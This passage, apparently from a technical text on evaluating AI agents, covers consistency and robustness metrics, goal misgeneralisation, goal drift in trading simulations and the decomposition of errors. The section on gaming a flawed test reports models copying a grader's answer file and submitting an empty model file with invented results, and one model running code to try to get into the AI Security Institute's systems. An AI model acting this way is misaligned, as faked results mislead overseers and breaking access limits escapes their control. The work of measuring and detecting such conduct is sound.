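In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University combined repeated runs and reworded inputs in one evaluation. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026.

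The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

The agents attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero wherever they could. They then changed one thing at a time:

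- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos.
- Software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into calls to tools, with a probability of 0.2 per call.
- The tools' data changed format, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and fields got new names.

#### The consistency formulas

For each task $t$, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of its runs that succeed. The task's own score is

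$$C_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

and outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of these scores over all $T$ tasks. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all the outcomes are the same, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The score depends on the number of runs. A task with an even chance of success should contribute 0, but with five runs it contributes 0.2 on average, because five outcomes can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. For $K$ runs, replacing $C_{\text{out}}$ with $(K C_{\text{out}} - 1)/(K - 1)$ removes this bias. Otherwise, testers should compare only scores from equal numbers of runs.

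Trajectory consistency measures how similar the agent's actions are from run to run. It has two versions, which average over all pairs of runs $i$ and $j$ of the same task:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}_t^{(i,j)}, \qquad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{TK(K-1)}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\hat d_t^{(i,j)}$$

The first version compares how often each type of action occurs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if two runs use every type in the same proportions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no type in common. The second version compares the order of the actions. Here $\hat d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests. The proportions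 are identical, so JSD is 0 and the first score is 1. Two substitutions turn one sequence into the other and each has four actions, so $\hat d$ is 2/4 and the second score is 0.5.

The study also measures how much the cost of a run varies and averages the outcome, trajectory and cost scores into a single consistency score.

#### The robustness ratios

Each of the three changes has its own ratio, all with the same form:

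$$R = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy under normal conditions and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{changed}}$ is the accuracy after the change. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Because the score is capped at 1, chance can only lower it when a change has no effect. For example, if the agent's measured accuracy is 80% before such a change and equally likely to be 76% or 84% after it, the score will be 0.95 or 1, with an average of 0.975.

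Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a high average. To measure predictability, they have the agent rate its confidence after each task. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that rating and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

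#### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence ratings matched their real success rates much better, but outcome consistency stayed low. Agents generally chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order.

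Models differed more in their robustness to paraphrases than to tool faults or format changes. Most had robustness ratios near 1 for faults and formats, but the ratios for paraphrases varied widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that misreading a request does less damage on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can start an entirely different search. In a smaller study of two older models, Gupta also found that wording matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% when the requests were paraphrased and padded with irrelevant details or corrections.

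The fault test was milder than a probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published procedure, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that end in an error the agent can see is therefore

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.02$$

An agent that makes 20 calls would encounter such an error in only about a third of its runs. The high ratios for faults show that the agents coped with occasional errors, and a harsher test might have revealed differences between the models.

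The format changes were also fairly small, as the researchers acknowledge. Raj and colleagues tested a larger change with Kimi-K2 on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. When they required XML instead of the more common JSON, accuracy fell to 0.1% because the model kept producing malformed XML.

The paraphrases also sometimes change a question's difficulty. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. The correct answer is the same, so the change preserves the task, but a correct answer to the paraphrase is weaker evidence of reasoning.

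Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same developers. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. This is plausible for trajectories, but a simpler possible explanation for the consistent outcomes is that the smaller models reliably failed.

### When consistency is no virtue

A task that an agent fails on all five runs scores $(2 \times 0 - 1)^2 = 1$ for outcome consistency, the same as a task it always solves. Some models in the Princeton study became more consistent on harder GAIA questions, which the researchers attribute to low accuracy. An agent graded against a wrong answer key also fails every time, so the faulty tasks in τ-bench looked perfectly consistent. This may explain why removing them did not reliably raise consistency.

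Outcome consistency should therefore be reported with accuracy. For example, two agents might both succeed in 60% of runs, but one always solves the same six tasks out of ten, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. With many runs, the first agent has an outcome consistency of 1 and a 60% chance of solving a randomly chosen task five times in a row. For the second agent, these figures are 0.04 and 8%. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find the four tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

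Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability should be measured separately even as models become more capable. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be reliable, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that researchers keep building harder benchmarks, and that models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The formula shows how quickly the objection gains force. If average accuracy is $a$, then outcome consistency is at least

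$$(2a - 1)^2$$

because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. The minimum is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring outcome consistency on a benchmark that a model has nearly solved therefore adds little. The objection is much weaker for robustness, since a model that gets 99% on the original wording can still do badly on a paraphrase.

Varied trajectories are often harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Differences in which tools the agent called, or in what order, predicted failure, but differences in the details of the calls, such as "Alice" versus "alice", did not. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Part of this link comes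 from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. A run that took another valid route, without one of those tools, would have counted as both inconsistent and wrong.

Whether an agent should take the same steps on every run depends on its use. An auditor who has to approve the agent's procedure wants it to be the same every time, while someone brainstorming with it wants variety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the average when variety is useful.

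An agent can also follow a stable trajectory and still fail. Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on data-transformation tasks with changes such as reordered columns. It used the same types of action in almost the same proportions throughout, with consistency scores of 0.96 to 0.98. Its accuracy was low, however, and they concluded that it was consistently wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. For example, if the CoinRun agent ran past the coin on all five attempts at a level, its outcome consistency on that level would be 1.

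## Testing which goal the behaviour serves

To find out which goal an agent's behaviour serves, the tester lists candidate goals before the runs and scores every run against each one. The tester scores a random or broken policy against the same goals for comparison, and separately checks whether the agent can still do the intended task under the shift.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies language models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Although every label was correct, the models learned to choose answers by position rather than content, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level.

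A tester could give such a model 200 new four-option questions in which the correct answer, option A and the longest option are always three separate choices. The table shows an invented result.

| Option chosen | Model | Random guessing (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 22 | 50 |
| Option A | 160 | 50 |
| The longest option | 10 | 50 |
| The remaining option | 8 | 50 |

The model clearly favours A, but it might do so only when it can't answer the question. To check, the tester can ask the same questions without any options. If the model gets 150 right, it must have chosen A on at least 110 questions that it could answer, because it chose another option only 40 times. If it gets only 20 right, most of its failures are capability failures.

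Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, combine the capability test and the random baseline in one score:

$$G = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average reward for a given goal, $R_0$ is a random policy's average reward, and $R_c$ is the average reward the agent would earn if it used its abilities fully. A model that knew 150 of the 200 answers and guessed the rest would get about 81% right. For the goal of answering correctly, $G$ is $(0.11 - 0.25)/(0.81 - 0.25) = -0.25$, which is worse than random. For the goal of choosing A, which requires no knowledge, $G$ is $(0.80 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) \approx 0.73$.

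Everitt and colleagues had models build the tallest tower they could from two simulated blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They measured how accurately each model could estimate a single height, then simulated the towers that a model with such errors would build. Most of the eight models, all now old, did worse than their own simulation, often because they took too few measurements. A low $G$ doesn't show what other goal an agent has, if any, and may mean only that combining several skills is harder than using each alone.

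The random baseline shows how much of a behaviour is accidental. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, an agent that had learned the intended goal still picked up shields after the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues found that it did so at about the same rate as a random agent, so it was probably walking into them by accident. The agent trained on short runs collected shields faster.

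Sometimes it is better to compare the same agent across matched environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, move through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but still picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its few inefficient moves, 75% went towards the key. In open space, up to half of random moves would also go towards the key, so the excess over chance is smaller than it looks.

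Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in about 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. The agent's choice of route revealed the key's influence, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

### Agents and devices

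Langosco and colleagues give a formal test of whether a run looks goal-directed at all. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in a run. Under one, an agent was trying to earn some reward $R$. Under the other, a "device" was following a fixed rule $d$ for what to do in each state, with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

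$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities, meaning how plausible each reward or rule was before the run. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward under the shift is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its runs.

The evidence builds up with each move. Suppose a maze has 25 equally likely goal squares, and only one fits the route the system took. An agent makes the best move with probability 0.9, while a device's move in each square is a random one of four. The first $n$ moves along the route then have a probability of about $0.9^n/25$ under the agent explanation and $0.25^n$ under the device explanation. After two moves these are 0.032 and 0.063, so the device is more likely. After ten moves they are 0.014 and 0.000001.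 With 1,000 possible goals instead of 25, the agent explanation would become more likely after six moves instead of three.

Langosco and colleagues computed the two probabilities exactly in a gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
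|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the familiar maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after it moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the stuck policy from the others, but it gives the same probability to the misguided policy, which goes to the old position, and the one that always succeeds. Those two can be told apart by the reward they receive. To find out which goal the misguided policy has, the tester computes the probability of each reward function $R$ given the run $\tau$, which is proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$. The most probable goal should be the old goal square.

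The conclusion about the stuck policy depends on the priors. A probability of 0.0674 means odds of about 14 to 1 against an agent, so a tester who had initially thought agents 20 times as likely as devices would have concluded that the policy was more likely an agent. A tester can list every possible goal in a gridworld, but nobody can do this for a coding agent, let alone assign sensible priors to the goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation soon becomes intractable. For CoinRun and the other games, they proposed likely goals by hand and checked them with further experiments.

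### Retained capability and another goal

Shah and colleagues' criteria need no priors and apply to any learning system. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, under the shift, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning.

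The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. For example, a CoinRun agent might run skilfully to the end of every level with a camera that cannot register coins. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation because the agent is goal-directed but receives little reward. Shah and colleagues' definition counts it as a capability failure because an agent that cannot detect coins cannot pursue them. This second definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because the agent needs a better camera.

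Their arithmetic dialogues with Gopher show how to apply the criteria. All ten examples in the prompt had two unknown variables, and the test expressions had zero to three. The table compares the number of questions expected under each candidate goal with what the model typically did.

| | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for unknown values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
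| Ask for unknown values, but always ask something | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gopher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only expressions with no unknowns distinguish the intended goal from the one that fits the model's behaviour. Given such an expression, the model asked a needless question, "What's 6?", but then gave the right answer, so it could evidently do the sum. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. To complete the capability test, a tester could add one example with no unknowns to the prompt and see whether the needless questions stop.

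How much tuning counts as "a little" is a matter of judgement, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. Another of their examples is hard to classify under it. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it chopped so slowly that speeding up always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared the whole area and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. Shah and colleagues interpret this as evidence that its goal was to chop as fast as possible. But the agent had little experience of scarcity and needed a lot more training to cope with it, so one could also argue that it lacked the ability to manage a forest.

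### Goal drift in long runs

An agent's behaviour can also move away from its assigned goal during a run, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with language models managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) assigned a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without instructing it to switch. Each stock served one goal or the other.

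They used two scores, one for what the agent buys and one for what it fails to sell:

$$D_{\text{action}} = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\, 0), \qquad D_{\text{inaction}} = \max(\psi_e - \psi_b,\, 0)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal, and $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks serving the competing goal. The subscript $e$ marks the run under test, and $b$ marks a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in stocks serving its assigned goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, then $D_{\text{action}} = 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. Without the baseline, an agent that always keeps a fifth of its money in cash would wrongly appear to have drifted.

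Setting negative values to zero biases the average score slightly upward. If pressure has no effect but $\phi_e$ is equally likely to be five points above or below the baseline, the average score is 0.025 instead of zero. A second set of baseline runs, scored as if they were test runs, would show how large the bias is.

In these now dated results, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plainly worded profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 such runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 steps. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

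Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, the drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. They advised against using the test to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best model tested.

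#### The follow-up and its new score

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the trading simulation. With profit as the assigned goal, every model except GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue that run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have produced a different ranking.

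The follow-up replaced the cumulative score with one for each moment $t$:

$$D_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

$S_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and $B_t$ is the total. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. The change can reverse the ranking of two agents. The table shows both scores after ten quarters for three imaginary agents that receive $1 million each quarter. Prices stay constant, and the baseline agent always invests everything correctly.

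| Agent | Cumulative $D_{\text{action}}$ | Momentary $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong stocks for five quarters, then sells them and buys the right ones | 0.33 | 0 |
| Buys the wrong stocks for five quarters, then buys the right ones but keeps the old | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Buys the right stocks for nine quarters, then sells them and buys the wrong ones | 0.53 | 1 |

The cumulative score is nearly the same for the agent that is half recovered and the one that has just abandoned its goal. The momentary score distinguishes them, but its final value does not reflect the five bad quarters of the agent that recovered. Plotting $D_t$ over the whole run shows both the difference between the agents and those bad quarters. The momentary score also has no baseline, so an agent that keeps all its money in cash scores 0.5, the same as one that splits it evenly between the two kinds of stock.

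The momentary score is also ambiguous when agents fail to sell. After inheriting a run in which GPT-4o mini had bought low-emission stocks, most models put all their new money into profitable ones but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the entire budget and the same models had recovered fully elsewhere. But many of these agents correctly identified their goal, so they may have overlooked the old holdings or failed to manage the sale. A tester could give the same portfolio to a fresh copy of the model, without the history, and see if it sells. If it does, the history is responsible; otherwise, the score reflects a limit on ability or an unclear instruction.

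Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. The original prompt did not say that the budget included stocks the agent already held. When Menon and colleagues added this detail, GPT-5-mini went from partly drifting to consistently following its goal. The other models changed little.

In a second environment, an emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the most severe cases first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that appeared in the queue. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four mistakes are possible, and putting one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones makes two of them, for a score of 0.5. Most models recovered well even when they started from a run that had already drifted. The score measures departure from the assigned goal rather than harm, since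 many people would prefer the agent that drifted here.

### Gaming a flawed test

Goal misgeneralisation lowers the score on a sound test, because the agent does something other than what the test rewards. An agent can also pass a flawed test without doing the task, which is usually called reward hacking. The score then stays high, so the tester has to look for reward hacking separately.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, independently judges whether each run's result is correct and whether the agent exploited a weakness in the set-up. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of answers left for the grader and copied them in two calls. The run counted as both correct and exploitative. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked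 submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. That run passed the visible check but failed when the grader recomputed the results.

When Thaman removed the answer file, the same agent solved the log task honestly, so it already had the ability. Its goal is still unclear, because copying correct answers also produces a correct result. A tester could put a few wrong entries in the file. An agent that wants the right entries should notice that the file conflicts with the log, at least if it checks, while an agent that wants only to match the grader's file would copy the wrong entries.

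Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model as R1-Zero but had less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap. Simple protections, such as hiding the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing the success rate. More important for testing under distribution shift, models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on familiar tasks may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

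In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that agents have many opportunities to cheat each day, so even a small rate adds up. If opportunities are independent, an agent with a 0.8% rate has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and an agent with a 4.1% rate has a 98% chance. These rates are not comparable with Thaman's, because a cheating rate depends on how tempting the scenarios are and how hard it is to complete the tasks honestly.

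Capability alone does not seem to determine how often a model cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its hacking exercises, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. Such a case shows what an agent does when no honest solution exists, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent would do if it could succeed honestly.

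Asking a model which goal its behaviour serves is not a reliable test. When questioned, AISI's models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In Arike and colleagues' trading runs, by contrast, the goals the models stated at the end agreed well with their drift scores. Neither result shows that a stated goal caused the behaviour, so the tester should treat it as one more candidate goal and score it against the recorded actions.

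Several methods can detect cheating in those records. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming tasks to compare hidden tests, judge models and alerts for edited test files. Judge models worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests also cannot catch an agent that copies a correct answer, as o3 did.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

If a system pursues a wrong goal, one might expect its errors to point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide errors into a systematic part and an inconsistent part. They run the same model on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and compute

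$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct one, and variance is how much the outputs scatter around their average. The totals are sums over all tasks. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

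For coding tasks, they record which unit tests each attempt passes. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt passes a given test, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The systematic part of the error is then $(1-p)^2$ and the inconsistent part is $p(1-p)$. They add up to $1-p$, so for a single test

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

A test that the agent passes 70% of the time has an incoherence of 0.7. A test it almost never passes has an incoherence near zero, whether the agent is pursuing another goal or cannot write the code.

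Systematic error does not prove that an agent is pursuing a goal. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. If it gets stuck there every time, its error is entirely systematic. Even random choices can look mostly systematic. If a model picks at random among the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question, two-thirds of its squared error is bias, because the average of its choices still differs from the right answer.

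Inconsistent error does not rule out a goal either. An agent that always follows its partner has a single goal, but it will visit different spheres if the partner takes a different route each time. To detect that goal, the tester has to score the runs against "follow the partner", not only against the correct outcome.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were much less consistent than those with shorter reasoning, although about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more inconsistent on the hardest ones. From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more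 like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The prediction goes beyond what the experiments tested. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old, and most of the tasks had a clear correct answer that was probably close to what training had rewarded. Few tasks gave the model a rival goal. Hägele and colleagues expect that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. They also note that bias has no clear definition for open-ended answers without a target, so for their open-ended safety questions they could measure only how much the answers varied.

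### When several goals fit

Any finite set of runs is consistent with more than one goal. An agent that has collected the coin in a thousand levels may have the goal of collecting it in every level, or in every level except one it has not yet seen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a related problem goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that a world model guides its actions.

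The objection is correct, but it applies to any generalisation from data, and a tester can still compare explanations. The most practical way is to use half of the runs to choose a description of the goal, write down what it predicts for the other half, and compare its success with that of rival descriptions. Brown and Young's preference scores for maze agents passed such a test by predicting most choices between pairs of objects left out of the fit. A goal with an exception for one unseen level makes the same predictions as the simple goal everywhere else, so the runs give no reason to prefer it. In the agents-and-devices test, a tester can give such contrived goals a low prior.

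Some ambiguities about the goal don't matter to the user. In CoinRun, the tester needs to separate "move right" from "go to the wall" only if the agent might meet a wall that it can pass through. The list of candidate goals should come from the situations where people will use the system. If two goals on the list would lead to different actions there, the tester needs at least one run that separates them. If no such run is possible, the tester should report both goals.

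Behaviour is weakest as evidence of a system's goal when the system can recognise a test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well because doing so serves that goal, and that more runs of the same test would not expose it. They therefore also examined their grid-walking model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal square. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, even when the map was inaccurate. Such a map can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. If an agent walks to the wrong square and its internal map places the goal square there, it is probably pursuing the right goal with bad information.

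## Computing and reporting the loss under shift

Once every run has a score, the tester has two sets of results, one from ordinary tasks and one from shifted tasks. The tester can compute the loss from these in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Difference, ratio and log-odds

Suppose a shift lowers one model's success rate from 90% to 72% and another's from 50% to 40%.

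| Measure | 90% to 72% | 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 18 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of shifted to ordinary success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.25 | 0.41 |

The log-odds of a success rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same logit used in effective robustness. The first model's odds of success shrink by a factor of 3.5 and the second's by a factor of 1.5. The models are equally robust by the ratio, and the second is more robust by the other two measures, but the first still succeeds far more often after the shift.

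The difference in success rates measures how many more tasks fail under shift, so it suits someone who has to deal with the extra failures. The ratio suits a shift that makes some tasks impossible for every model. If losing a tool rules out a random fifth of all tasks, every model keeps 80% of its successes. The strongest model loses the most percentage points, but it would be odd to call it the most fragile. Log-odds are most useful near 0% and 100%, though they are undefined at those exact values. A fall from 99% to 98% is a difference of one percentage point and a ratio of 0.99, but it doubles the number of failures and lowers the log-odds by 0.70.

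Some studies cap the ratio at 1, as Rabanser and colleagues do. The cap lowers the average and hides improvements under shift, which can be a sign that the shifted tasks are easier.

### Weak models that look robust

A model that scores near chance before the shift has little room to get worse. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) studied how well simple classifiers could use a language model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones as the statements became less familiar. It left the smallest Llama model out of its comparison of sizes because that model started at an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The larger ones started at 0.94 or more.

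Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, handle this problem by giving each model two scores. Their models predict the paths of vehicles in traffic. Quality compares a model with a naive one that sees only a vehicle's own past path, without the map or other traffic. Stability compares a model with a copy of itself trained and tested on a random split of the data, where there is no shift. Both scores have the same form:

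$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\sqrt{\frac{e_m^{\text{ref}}(\text{seen})}{e_m(\text{seen})}\cdot\frac{e_m^{\text{ref}}(\text{unseen})}{e_m(\text{unseen})}}$$

Here $e_m$ is the model's error on measure $m$, $e_m^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's error, and $M$ is a set of five measures. "Seen" scenes resemble the training data, and "unseen" scenes are shifted. A score above 1 means the model's errors are smaller than the reference's. The table averages the published scores over three shifts: heavier background traffic, more dangerous scenes and different road layouts.

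| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model has the highest stability but performs by far the worst. Its stability was 0.954 under each of the first two shifts and 1.194 with different road layouts, a rise that capping the score at 1 would have hidden. In that last test, its position errors were about a quarter lower than in the random split on both seen and unseen scenes, so the new split probably made the scenes easier for it.

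The two scores can still be misleading. Wayformer's stability on dangerous scenes was 1.033, yet its collision rate was 27% higher on the unseen scenes than on the seen ones. Holding out the dangerous scenes had made the seen ones easier, and that gain offset the loss. Wayformer also had a higher collision rate than the naive model in every condition. It still had the best quality score because its accurate positions outweighed the collisions in the average.

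A tester can apply the same idea to a coding agent by comparing its success rate on shifted tasks with its rate on ordinary tasks and with the rate of a simple baseline, such as an older model, on the shifted tasks.

### Effective robustness when the training data is unknown

Effective robustness deals with weak models by comparing each model with others of the same in-distribution accuracy. For language models, it is hard to say which test set is in-distribution. Shi and colleagues, who showed that the choice of reference set can reverse a comparison, predict shifted accuracy from two reference sets at once:

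$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets. One test used 107 image models trained on ImageNet, on captioned web images from the LAION collection, or on a mixture of both. ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Adding accuracy on a LAION test set as a second predictor raised this to 98%. The models trained only on LAION seemed 9.5 points more robust than ImageNet accuracy alone predicted, but this advantage disappeared when both predictors were used.

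For coding models, the reference sets could be programming-contest problems and repairs to well-known public projects, with private company code as the shifted set. A model trained heavily on the public projects would then look less fragile than if those projects were the only reference.

But Shi and colleagues say that their method requires full knowledge of the training data, and they trained most of their models themselves on known mixtures. Testers can rarely do either with commercial language models, and there are few such models to fit. The formula has three coefficients, so it can usually fit three models perfectly, and a good fit to five or six proves little. A tester in this position can report that a model does better on private code than others with similar scores on two named benchmarks, but won't know whether private code is out-of-distribution for that model.

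### Pairing tasks and resampling them whole

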